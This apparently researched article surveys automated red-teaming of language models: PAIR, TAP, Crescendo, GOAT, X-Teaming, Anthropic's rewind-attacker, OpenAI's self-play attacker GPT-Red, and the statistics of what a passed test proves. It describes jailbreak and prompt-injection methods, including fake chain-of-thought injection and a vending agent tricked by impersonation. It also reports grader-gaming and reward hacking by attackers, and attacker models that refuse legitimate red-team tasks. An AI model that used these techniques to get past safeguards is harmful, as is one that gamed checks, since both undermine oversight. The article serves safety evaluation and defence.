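Chao and colleagues found that their attacker was most likely to succeed on its first or second try along a single line of attack. Further tries helped less and less, and in runs of more than 50 the attacker got stuck repeating itself. They settled on 30 separate lines of attack with up to three tries each, for a maximum of 90 calls.

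*Red-TTT* (2026) argues that for existing attackers, whose weights stay fixed during an attack, success depends "almost entirely on the sampling budget". Evidence from Mehrotra and colleagues suggests this claim is too strong, since their full attacker had the most success with the fewest calls. Even so, a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the budget and how the attacker used it.

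### Five published designs

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), an automated attacker that Chao and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the history of its attempts to refine its next message. The target receives each message without the earlier ones, so PAIR is adaptive but not fully a multi-turn test. It achieved 88% of 100 harmful goals on Vicuna, a small open model, 48% on GPT-4, 4% on Llama 2 and none on Claude 2.

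Mehrotra and colleagues built TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), an attacker that extends PAIR with branching and pruning. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes it as a form of beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of the best-scoring candidates at each round. In the developers' own comparison on GPT-4o, TAP achieved 94% of goals and PAIR 78%, and TAP used 60% fewer calls. Screening GPT-4-Turbo's answers with Llama Guard, an early classifier, only reduced the share of goals TAP achieved from 84% to 80%.

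Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft developed Crescendo, an attack that starts a conversation with something harmless and escalates gradually. The target remembers the earlier turns, and the attack can back up after a refusal. The team first carried it out by hand and then automated it. They report that the automated version did 29–61% better than earlier techniques on GPT-4 and 49–71% better on Google's Gemini Pro.

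GOAT, the Generative Offensive Agent Tester, gives a general-purpose model descriptions of seven known attack techniques and lets it choose and combine them in a conversation of up to five turns. Pavlova and colleagues ran ten conversations per goal, giving the target up to 50 chances to fail, and counted the goal as achieved if any conversation produced an unsafe answer. By that measure, GOAT achieved 97% of goals on Llama 3.1 and 88% on GPT-4-Turbo.

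*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divided the attacker's work among several components. A planner drafts up to 50 different plans for a conversation, an attacker carries them out, a verifier scores every answer from 1 to 5, and an optimiser rewrites the message if the score drops. The system achieved 98.1% of its goals on DeepSeek V3 and, with a larger budget, 96.2% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a reputation for being nearly immune to single-message attacks. Trying a wider variety of plans raised success on a Llama model trained specifically to resist multi-turn attacks, from 70.7% with ten plans to 97.6% with 40, but another ten plans added nothing.

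These percentages don't reliably rank the five designs, because they come from tests with different targets, goals, budgets and graders. Even the software around an attacker can change its score. In *AJAR*, Dou and Yang (2026) put X-Teaming under the control of an auditing agent inside a new framework for running multi-turn attacks, and X-Teaming's success rate rose from 65% to 76%.

Newer models are also much harder to jailbreak. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack, which made hundreds of thousands of attempts at 7,826 harmful goals. A panel of three judge models rechecked every apparent success. Both models resisted most of the attacks, although the study concludes that the overall figures understate the remaining weakness. The near-total success rates of 2024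 and 2025 are good evidence that conversation was a neglected weakness in the models of that time, but they don't describe current models.

### Anthropic's rewind-attacker

In rewind-attacker, Anthropic's cybersecurity test of Fable 5.1's safeguards, a helpful-only model plays the red-teamer and can make up to 400 calls to the target. When the safeguards block a message, the attacker finds out and can return to an earlier state to try a different approach.

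Each task runs in a container, a sealed software environment that prevents the attacker from doing damage outside the test. The tasks cover ransomware, large-scale data theft, the exploitation of published software flaws, remote control of compromised machines, and self-replication. Each has a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files and contacting a control server, and a program checks whether the goal was met.

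Checking the result with a program has a considerable advantage over asking another language model whether an answer looks dangerous. A target might produce pages of alarming text that contain no usable attack, and a text grader could count this as a safety failure, but the program would not. However, the program only confirms the result. It doesn't measure how much of the work the target did, and a capable attacker with no refusals might do some of it alone. Anthropic also uses a separate grader to look for reward hacking, which means satisfying a check without doing what the check is meant to measure.

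For the Fable 5.1 release, Anthropic tightened the containers, added a monitor for escapes, removed two tasks that no longer worked and added seven new ones. It then reran the whole test on Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. This would be hard with people, who would have learned from the first model by the time they attacked the fourth. An automated attacker can start each run with no memory of the earlier ones.

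Anthropic also standardised on eight runs per model, because the attacker's choices vary from run to run. If an attacker completes a task in 10% of runs, a single run will usually miss it, while eight runs have a 57% chance of catching it. More runs also narrow the margin of error, which matters when two models' results are close.

Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 is about as robust as Fable 5. This finding is useful to a developer whose new model is better at hacking than the old one, because it suggests that the safeguards have not become easier to defeat. But the comparison doesn't establish that either model is robust enough.

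Whether 400 calls is generous depends on the attacker. It is more than four times PAIR's maximum, and rewinding lets the attacker get more from each call. Rewinding is also realistic, since Russinovich and colleagues could edit and resubmit a refused message in some public chat services and had to start over only in the others. But a real attacker who kept triggering blocks might lose the account long before the 400th call, while an organised group could make far more calls by dividing the work among many accounts.

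### Simulated users with a script

Anthropic's other multi-turn tests put less emphasis on the attacker succeeding. For each test case, experts on Anthropic's usage policies specify an imaginary user's persona, goals and tactics. Claude Opus 4.6 then plays this user and writes each message in response to the target's last answer. Anthropic grades the whole conversation against a rubric for that kind of harm. The share of conversations that pass is called the appropriate response rate.

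Anthropic's new test of influence operations (coordinated campaigns to deceive the public) uses 160 conversations, ten generated from each of sixteen such scenarios. The simulated users reveal their deceptive purpose gradually, and many of their requests look like ordinary work, such as debugging code or editing copy. Partial help towards a harmful result counts as a failure, so a target that does most of a harmful job and declines only the last step still fails.

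A simulated user adapts message by message, as rewind-attacker does, but it follows a strategy that people chose in advance. It doesn't search through hundreds of attempts for the one that works. The target's failure rate therefore estimates how often it would mishandle that kind of conversation, while rewind-attacker tests whether a determined opponent can succeed at all.

For conversations about suicide, how often a model fails is more relevant than its worst case. A distressed person isn't trying to defeat the safeguards, and a model that fails in 40% of such conversations is a serious problem even if no single answer is catastrophic. For ransomware, one success may be enough to do great damage, so it makes sense to search for the worst case.

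Scripts also let a developer test a specific concern. If an expert worries that a model will comply when a harmful request is presented as academic research, the expert can script a user who does this. An attacker without a script might never try this approach, or might abandon it for something that works faster. But a script covers only what its writer thought of, and its tactics can become outdated just as a list of prompts can, even though the conversation changes with the target. Readers also can't compare the resulting rates between kinds of harm, because each rubric sets its own standard.

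Anthropic has moved towards this design over time. When it tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it combined automatically generated conversations with ones that policy experts conducted by hand. It filtered thousands of these with rubrics and had people review the possible violations. It described the results mostly in words. Opus 4 behaved similarly to its predecessor, it reported, and long conversations, or ones presented as research, sometimes drew answers that were not clearly harmless. Anthropic later reported rates, which make it easier to see whether a new model has improved, though policy experts still read transcripts to work out what went wrong.

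### Why the attacker is often a helpful-only model

A model trained to refuse harmful requests will often refuse to help attack another model, because to it an instruction to get bomb-making advice from a chatbot looks much like a request for bomb-making advice. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, a co-author of the Dreadnode paper, told Help Net Security that the agent organising a test sometimes refuses to build legitimate attacks because it interprets the operator's goal as harmful. The problem is worst for sensitive subjects such as self-harm and weapons of mass destruction, where developers may most want the results.

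Chao and colleagues saw signs of this in 2023 when they compared three attackers on the same 100 goals. Mixtral, an open model, succeeded on 88% and the much smaller Vicuna on 78%. GPT-3.5, the largest of the three, came last at 69% and needed almost three times as many calls per success as Mixtral. The team suspected that GPT-3.5's safety training was partly responsible, although the model may also have had more trouble producing messages in the required format.

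An attacker's refusals can make the target look safer than it is. Suppose a test has 100 goals, and the attacker refuses to work on 30 and succeeds on 35 of the other 70. If the tester counts the refusals as failed attacks, the attack success rate is 35%, but it is 50% on the goals the attacker tried. Leaving the refused goals out of the calculation wouldn't fully solve the problem, because they are probably among the most dangerous.

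Using a helpful-only model avoids this. Pavlova and colleagues built GOAT on such a model, whose training included many borderline harmful examples, each paired with a helpful answer. The model was not specifically trained for red-teaming and learned the techniques from instructions in its prompt.

Anthropic was using a similar attacker by May 2025. To test Claude Opus 4 with StrongREJECT, a public benchmark of resistance to jailbreaks, it had a version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 without safety training write the attacks. Without extended thinking, at least one attack worked for 18.21% of the benchmark's harmful requests to Opus 4, and for 31.95% of those to the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. With extended thinking, the rates fell to 2.24% for Opus 4 and 10.22% for Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic cautioned that these results apply only to the jailbreaks in the evaluation. The attacker was from an earlier generation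 than Opus 4, and a stronger one might have found more attacks that worked.

Not every role requires a model without refusals. Anthropic uses Opus 4.6 to play its simulated users and doesn't describe that model as helpful-only. Speaking as an anxious teenager or an evasive campaign manager presumably triggers fewer refusals than planning a ransomware attack. Outside researchers usually have to work without a frontier developer's helpful-only models. Dreadnode used Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as both attacker and grader because it was less likely to refuse. The researchers who most need an independent result may therefore have to use a weaker attacker than the developer has.

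## Attackers trained to attack

PAIR, TAP and GOAT each prompt a general-purpose model to act as the attacker. The model's weights never change, so what it learns about a target in one run is lost by the next unless somebody adds it to the prompt. A developer can instead train the attacker by reinforcing behaviour that led to successful attacks, so that its weights retain what it learned for later tests. Training costs much more than writing a prompt. Trained attackers also tend to repeat themselves, as Perez and colleagues' attacker did in 2022.

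### Why a plain success reward produces one trick

In reinforcement learning, a model in some state takes an action and receives a reward. An attacker's state is its goal plus everything it has seen so far, including the target's earlier answers. Its action is the next message or the finished attack it submits. In the simplest design, the grader gives a reward of 1 for a valid failure and 0 otherwise. A failure is valid only if the attacker followed the rules of the test, for example by editing only what a real outsider could edit.

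Suppose the attacker knows several tricks. It uses trick *i* with probability *π*ᵢ, and that trick works with probability *q*ᵢ. Its average reward is

*π*₁*q*₁ + *π*₂*q*₂ + *π*₃*q*₃ + …

If an attacker has three tricks that work 60%, 55% and 50% of the time, it averages a 55% success rate by using them equally and 60% by using only the first. Using the best trick every time always gives the highest average, so training pushes the attacker towards doing that. But the developer wants to know about all three tricks, because a model repaired against the first may still be vulnerable to the others. Early luck makes this worse, because a trick that happens to work early gets more practice, while an untried one gets no reward.

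### Paying the attacker for variety

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, proposed OpenAI's first answer to this problem. They had a language model produce thousands of different goals, each with its own question for the grader, such as whether an answer explains in detail how to embezzle money. They then trained the attacker to write several attacks in a row on the same goal, with a reward made of four parts:

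reward = success × closeness to an example × novelty × brevity

novelty = 1 − similarity to the most similar earlier attack

The example is a simple attack on the assigned goal, which usually fails but keeps attacks on different goals from converging. The example counts only for the first attack in a series, and novelty counts only for the later ones. Because the team multiplied the parts of the score, a later attack that nearly copies an earlier one scores almost zero, however well it works. In one version, they removed the subject matter before measuring similarity, so an attacker couldn't score well on novelty by applying the same tactic to a new crime.

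In the tests, the attackers were the size of GPT-3.5 and had no safety training, and the target was GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives the results for jailbreaks. A diversity score near 0 means the attacks are nearly all alike.

| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with an example, no reinforcement learning | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained on success alone | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
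| Trained on goal-specific success and closeness to the example | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Trained on several attacks in a row, with novelty of style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The last attacker succeeded somewhat less often, but its attacks were much more varied. However, the 79% counts any answer that a general classifier judged unsafe. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the answer met the assigned goal, the attackers trained on several attacks in a row succeeded only 3% of the time. Half of their success reward came from the general classifier, and they had mostly learned to elicit answers it judged unsafe. The method worked better on prompt injection, where success was measured only by whether the attack met its specific goal. The success rate there rose from 2% for the prompted attacker to 35%, and the attacks kept most of their stylistic variety.

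Variety is also hard to measure. Attacks from a rival method got respectable diversity scores but looked fairly uniform to human readers. *DiveR-CT* (2024), which also uses reinforcement learning to seek varied attacks, reports that rewards for differing from past attacks can help at first but lose their effect as training continues.

By December 2025, OpenAI was using reinforcement learning in automated red-teaming of its ChatGPT Atlas browser agent, which reads pages and clicks on things for the user (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025).

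### How GPT-Red learns

OpenAI announced a much larger trained attacker, GPT-Red, in July 2026. It learns by self-play, training at the same time as the models it attacks, called defenders (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). Most of the training concerns prompt injection. An indirect injection is placed in something the defender reads while working, such as an email or a web page. A direct injection is a chat message meant to override higher-priority instructions, such as a developer's order never to reveal a PIN.

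One round of training goes like this:

1. The system picks a task, a defender and a place for the attack, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to send private data to an outside server.
2. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version.
3. Programs and language models check that the attack obeys the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
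4. The defender does its task with the attack in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieved its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defenders have to finish the task because they could otherwise learn to ignore every email and web page, which would make them safe but useless. OpenAI built most of the environments from its ordinary training tasks, including web research, office work and coding, so the defenders practise resisting attacks during work they will do after release.

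Each environment has a threat model, which defines what the attacker can see and change. GPT-Red can typically alter one tool response or a few ordinary files. It can't change privileged files, such as the one where a user keeps standing instructions for a coding agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text it will replace. After a trial, it sometimes also sees everything the defender did and the probabilities the defender assigned to its words, which a real attacker would rarely have.

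Wallace and colleagues tested a helpful-only attacker that had no special training, comparing independent attempts with a sequence of attempts in which it could learn from each result. The sequence produced more successes for the same number of calls, and its advantage grew as the number of calls increased. GPT-Red can also write programs that test many variants at once.

Even with these checks, the attackers found weaknesses in the graders. In one case, the defender's instructions banned Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese. The defender complied, and the grading program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues describe such ambiguous cases as a common trick of their attackers, so some of the recorded "failures" depend on how the instructions are interpreted.

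### Many defenders instead of one

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as the formula for average reward would predict. Training against several defenders changes what pays. Suppose there are two tricks and two defenders that the attacker meets equally often:

| | Works on defender 1 | Works on defender 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trick A | 60% | 10% |
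| Trick B | 20% | 50% |

An attacker that always uses the same trick succeeds 35% of the time, whichever one it picks. If it first works out which defender it faces, it can succeed 55% of the time. Identifying the defender only helps if no single trick works on all of them, so OpenAI included models that were highly robust to different types of attack. When Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine fixed defenders, many of the attacks it found for one failed on others, which suggests it had learned to tailor them.

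A defender that learns also pushes the attacker to find new tricks, because each trick works less often as the defender gets better at resisting it. In one self-play run, the attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist its current approach, then recovered as the attacker found another. Attackers trained against a defender that didn't learn became good at beating that defender but did worse against unfamiliar ones.

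The same series of experiments gives the best evidence that a trained attacker helps defence. Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-5-series model against three kinds of attacker: a prompted model, a prompted model that could try out its attacks first, and a model trained by self-play. Training against the self-play attacker improved the defender fastest and made it the most robust on separate tests.

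For the full run, OpenAI started from the weights of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used roughly as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 production model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest published safety training run of its kind. Choquette-Choo says in MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) that the scale offers some protection against imitators, because people could not easily train such an attacker. OpenAI is keeping GPT-Red internal.

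### What GPT-Red can break

An early version of GPT-Red found an attack that OpenAI's researchers had not seen before. OpenAI calls it a fake chain-of-thought attack. Many models reason in writing before they answer, and this attack imitates that writing, so the target treats the attacker's claims as conclusions it has already reached. MIT Technology Review later learned that an unconnected team had developed a very similar attack around the same time, though OpenAI maintains that GPT-Red found it first. The independent discovery makes it unlikely that the weakness exists only in OpenAI's training environments.

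The cleanest test of what GPT-Red's training added targeted Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 each tried to make Codex leak data in ten scenarios that were new to GPT-Red. Both attackers used the same software and had three independent runs each. Since GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, any difference should come from its training. The two made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept solving harder ones. The test had only ten scenarios, and its target was far from OpenAI's strongest model.

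GPT-Red also attacked Vendy, an agent built by the testing company Andon Labs to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. OpenAI had given GPT-Red a description of the system and a close simulation to practise on, so the trial shows that attacks can carry over from a good simulation to a live product. An attacker without such a simulation would have a harder time.

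### Training GPT-5.6 against it

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It sorted one set of attacks by how often they worked, trained the model on the weaker half, and kept the stronger half for testing. It also excluded some tasks from training, including all agentic coding tasks.

The headline result concerns fake chain-of-thought attacks. OpenAI reports that they succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. (Wallace and colleagues instead give the share of these attacks that each model resisted, which rose from 5.2% to 95.9%.) The other results vary widely with the source of the attacks:

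| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that failed |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 99.95% |
| New GPT-Red attacks in scenarios from a 2025 public competition | Over 96% |
| The strongest attacks, and tasks kept out of training | Just over 50% to 89% |
| Human-written attacks saved from the same competition | 100%, after correcting one grading error |

The first figure, which corresponds to a 0.05% failure rate, is the easiest to misread because it covers only attacks delivered directly in chat by the model whose attacks GPT-5.6 had trained on. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI's August update to the system card gave higher failure rates for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content. Even a 0.05% failure rate is not negligible against a persistent attacker. If each attempt independently had a 0.05% chance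 of success, an attacker would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts.

The attacks and tasks kept out of training are a better guide to what a new attacker might achieve, and GPT-5.6 failed on them at least 11% of the time. OpenAI picked some of these attacks because they were strong, so the rate overstates how often an average attack would work. The perfect score on human-written attacks offers narrower reassurance, because people wrote them in 2025 for older models and nobody adapted them to GPT-5.6.

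It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. GPT-5.1 was trained against prompt injection but not against attackers of this kind, and GPT-5.6 differs from it in many other ways. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had already contributed to the models in between, starting with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues and with GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. The smaller experiments that varied only the attacker support the claim that this training helps, but they don't measure how much of GPT-5.6's gain it explains. OpenAI reports that the model's normal abilities were unaffected, which makes it less likely that the model merely became more reluctant to act.

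OpenAI made all of these measurements itself, using its own attacker and environments and mostly its own graders. Some of its choices made the tests harder for the model than real use, since the competition scenarios left out the protections that surround the model in a product. But outsiders can't repeat the tests with GPT-Red while OpenAI keeps it private. Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University, told MIT Technology Review that the results look very promising and that it would be useful to know where human testing is most needed.

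### From prompt injection to harmful requests

The user is the victim of a prompt injection, and the model can mostly defend itself by ignoring instructions from sources that have no authority to give them. That defense doesn't work against the misuse that helpful-only variants are used to measure, such as a request for help with a weapon, because the request comes from the user and the model has to judge it by its content. A model that resists prompt injection may therefore still help a user do harm.

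GPT-Red had some training on jailbreaks. A rubric scored how close the defender's answer came to the most harmful answer possible, and the attacker tried to raise that score while the defender tried to lower it. Wallace and colleagues rejected attacks that didn't resemble a plausible conversation. They also rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden material and only asked for, say, a translation, because the answer would give a criminal nothing new. But they report no success rates for jailbreaks, and acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, images and attacks over several turns. MIT Technology Review describes it as weak at back-and-forth conversation, which is how many people would attack a chatbot.

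OpenAI has also used automated attacks against its misuse safeguards. In its account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, OpenAI says that intensive automated red-teaming of GPT-5.6's cybersecurity protections found universal jailbreaks, which work across many tasks, and that it improved its coverage of them. OpenAI doesn't attribute this work to GPT-Red.

Resistance to jailbreaks has not risen steadily since then. In its system card for two later models, OpenAI reports that it changed their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing jailbreak resistance get worse. thezvi, who quotes the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says this only partly fixed the problem.

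## The sceptics' case: why a pass proves little

Sceptics of red-teaming accept that it finds real failures, but they object to treating a test without failures as evidence that a model is safe enough to release. A successful attack gives the developer a transcript proving that the weakness exists. If every attack fails, the developer knows only that these attackers didn't succeed in the time they had, by this way of counting success.

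### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a developer makes *n* attempts to get harmful help from a model, and all of them fail. If each attempt independently had probability *p* of working, the chance of this clean result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with it, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

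*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 failed attempts, the developer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such attempts would work. More failed attempts lower the bound, but it never reaches zero.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a model with a given failure rate would get through a test without a single failure:

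| Attempts, all failed | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1% | If it is 0.1% | If it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | Almost 0% | 12.2% | 81.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 entries. A model that gives harmful help once in a thousand requests would get through all 520 without a failure more often than not. That failure rate might be tolerable if the harmful output is an insulting joke, but probably not if it is a working plan for a weapon.

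Even so, Kaur thinks some sceptics go too far. A clean result on 520 requests is about 14 times more likely from a model that fails 0.5% of the time than from one that fails 1% of the time, so it is strong evidence that the model is the safer one. If the two rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the clean result is only 1.3 times more likely from the safer model, and a single failure would shift the odds more than the clean result does. Kaur estimates that for failure rates below roughly 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean attempts could not shift the odds by a factor of two. For harms that rare, Kaur wants developers to rely on other kinds of evidence and stop asking for longer lists of requests.

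So the sceptics are right that a pass proves little about rare catastrophic failures, but they are mostly wrong about common ones. A pass also doesn't show how a model will handle requests unlike those in the test. Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that requests within a test set were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary use, and nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to compare the tests with.

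### When a thousand attempts are not a thousand trials

The rule of three assumes that each attempt is independent of the others. Test writers often produce many requests by varying a few templates, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the rest. Statisticians correct for this by estimating how many independent attempts the test is worth:

effective number of attempts = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

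Here *m* is the number of variants per template, and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a template are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Take 1,000 requests made from 40 templates with 25 variants each. If *ρ* is only 0.1, they are worth about 294 independent requests, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 1%. If the model treats all variants of a template alike, they are worth only 40, and the bound is above 7%. (Putting the corrected number into the rule of three gives a rough guide, not an exact bound.)

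Developers seldom publish enough for a reader to make this correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 test prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt but reported only how many prompts failed, not how many responses did, so nobody else can work out how often a user would have received a harmful response.

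An automated attacker makes independence harder to achieve because it bases each message on the last answer. Kaur therefore counts an adaptive campaign as one trial, however many messages it contains, which leaves very few trials. If the attacker failed at a task in all eight runs of a test like Anthropic's rewind-attacker test, the developer could rule out only success rates above about 31% per run.

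But one campaign can be worth far more than one prompt. Let *a* be the chance that a campaign breaks an unsafe model, and *b* the chance that it breaks an acceptably safe one. After *n* independent campaigns have all failed, the odds that the model is unsafe are the original odds multiplied by

((1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*))ⁿ

Suppose an attacker's campaign has a 90% chance of succeeding against an unsafe model (*a*) and a 10% chance against a safe one (*b*). A single failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. In one of Kaur's examples, a fixed list would need roughly 4,400 prompts to do the same. If *b* is 85% instead, a failed campaign cuts the odds by only a third, and if *a* and *b* are equal, it doesn't change them. These figures are invented for illustration, but they show why a high success rate isn't enough to make an attacker a good test. It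 also has to succeed more often on unsafe models than on safe ones.

A developer could estimate *a* by running the attacker against a known unsafe model, or positive control. A helpful-only variant is an obvious candidate, at least as a minimum check, because an attacker that can't complete a task with a model that doesn't refuse will also fail against a protected model, however weak its safeguards. Kaur observes that developers routinely build suitable controls but almost never report how often their attackers succeed against them. The estimate would be too high if the model under test recognised that it was being tested and the control didn't.

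### One success is enough

A real attacker can keep trying. If each of *k* attempts independently works with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If a model refuses 99% of the time, an attacker who makes 400 independent attempts, the number of calls Anthropic gives its rewind-attacker, has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The model therefore offers almost no protection against that attacker.

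This calculation can also be badly wrong, because *p* may differ between goals. Suppose that, averaged over all goals, 1% of attempts succeed. Each of the following is consistent with that average:

| How the 1% average arises | Share of goals achieved within 400 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every goal succeeds on 1% of attempts | 98% |
| Half the goals succeed on 2% of attempts, the rest never | 50% |
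| One goal in a hundred succeeds every time, the rest never | 1% |

A test with one attempt per goal can't distinguish these cases. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) saw the same effect in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 chat models under 49 sampling settings, which control how random the answers are, and collected 49 answers per request under each setting. A single answer was harmful about 20% of the time under nearly all settings. But the chance that at least one of the 49 was harmful rose as the answers became more random, because some requests that had almost never worked now worked occasionally.

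Attempts also affect one another. A capable attacker learns from each refusal, which can make success more likely than the formula predicts. A target that detects an attack may refuse everything that follows in the same conversation, which makes success less likely. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, others can succeed on their first try.

Developers can reply that monitoring limits *k*. If a developer suspends an account after 20 attempts instead of allowing 400, the chance of at least one success at 1% per attempt drops from 98% to 18%. But an attacker with 20 accounts has 400 attempts again unless the developer can link the accounts. The developer would have to test how well its monitoring links them, which an attack test run without monitoring can't measure.

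### Attackers who respond to the defence

A developer usually builds its safeguards against attacks it knows about and then tests them against similar attacks. Real attackers can then study the finished product. Suppose a defence stops 19 of 20 known methods every time and the last one half the time. In a test that uses each method equally, 2.5% of attacks would succeed, but an attacker who discovers which method works will succeed half the time.

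Defences that do well against a fixed set of attacks have repeatedly done worse once the attacker adapts to them. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues found that prompting looked effective on fixed questions but gave no significant protection against human attackers. Kaur attributes such results to models that have learned to refuse particular wordings without learning to avoid the underlying harm. GPT-5.6 likewise did much better against GPT-Red's direct injections than on the attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of its training. Kaur therefore wants developers to report results on unfamiliar families of attack alongside results on known ones.

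Automated attackers partly answer this objection, because they respond to the defence during the test. An attacker that can rewind the conversation, or that trains alongside its target, is a much better stand-in for a real opponent than a list of old prompts. But its abilities and budget limit how well it adapts, and the test ends on the release date, while real attackers carry on for months.

Developers can adapt after release too, by retraining a classifier or blocking a reported jailbreak. A pass therefore reflects the safeguards on the day of the test, and how quickly the developer repairs them also matters. This reply isn't available to developers that publish a model's weights, because they can't repair copies they don't control.

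Another reply is that safeguards come in layers. OpenAI treats its Critical level for cybersecurity as a reason to require stronger safeguards, and doesn't rely on the model's refusals alone. If three layers each let through 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 0.1% get past all three. If attacks that get past one layer tend to get past the others, the figure could be close to 10%. An adaptive attacker will look for those attacks, so developers have to attack the layers together to learn how much protection they give.

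### What an attack success rate counts

Chouldechova and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, argue that attack success rates often can't show which of two models is safer. They say a comparison is fair only if the two rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each rate measures its quantity accurately.

One of their examples fails the first condition. Huang and colleagues reported that their attack, Generation Exploitation, achieved 89% of its goals on a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an established attack. But Generation Exploitation produced 392 answers per goal and picked the most promising, while the established attack produced only one. If each answer had just a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 answers would include at least one harmful answer 98% of the time, so the comparison doesn't show which attack is better.

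Chouldechova and colleagues then sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They sent each request 50 times, with the model set to give highly random answers, and 83% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, and the best scored 88%. The two teams used different graders, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that much of an elaborate jailbreak's success can come from repeated attempts.

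The choice of test requests can distort a success rate just as much. In a category meant to cover political activities that break a provider's rules, Chu and colleagues reported a success rate above 80% for one attack on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues read the category's ten requests and found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on these requests mostly shows that the models answered permissible or borderline questions.

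Developers can avoid much of this by repeating one test on successive models with everything else held constant, as Anthropic did when it ran its rewind-attacker on four models. This approach is sound, but it needs a lot of data when failures are rare. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,679 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 0.5% and 1%. With AdvBench's 520 requests, the chance is only 23%. A finding that a new model is "about as robust" as the old one may therefore mean only that the test was too small to show a difference.

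### Graders make mistakes

Holding the grader constant doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Let *t* be the share of harmful answers that a grader catches, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. On average, the test will report

reported rate = *t* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both give harmful answers half the time, and a grader judges about 80% of each model's answers correctly. The reported failure rates are still 60% for the first model and 46% for the second. The grader catches 90% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, compared with 76% and 16% for the second. The mix of missed harmful answers and false alarms differs because the two models write differently.

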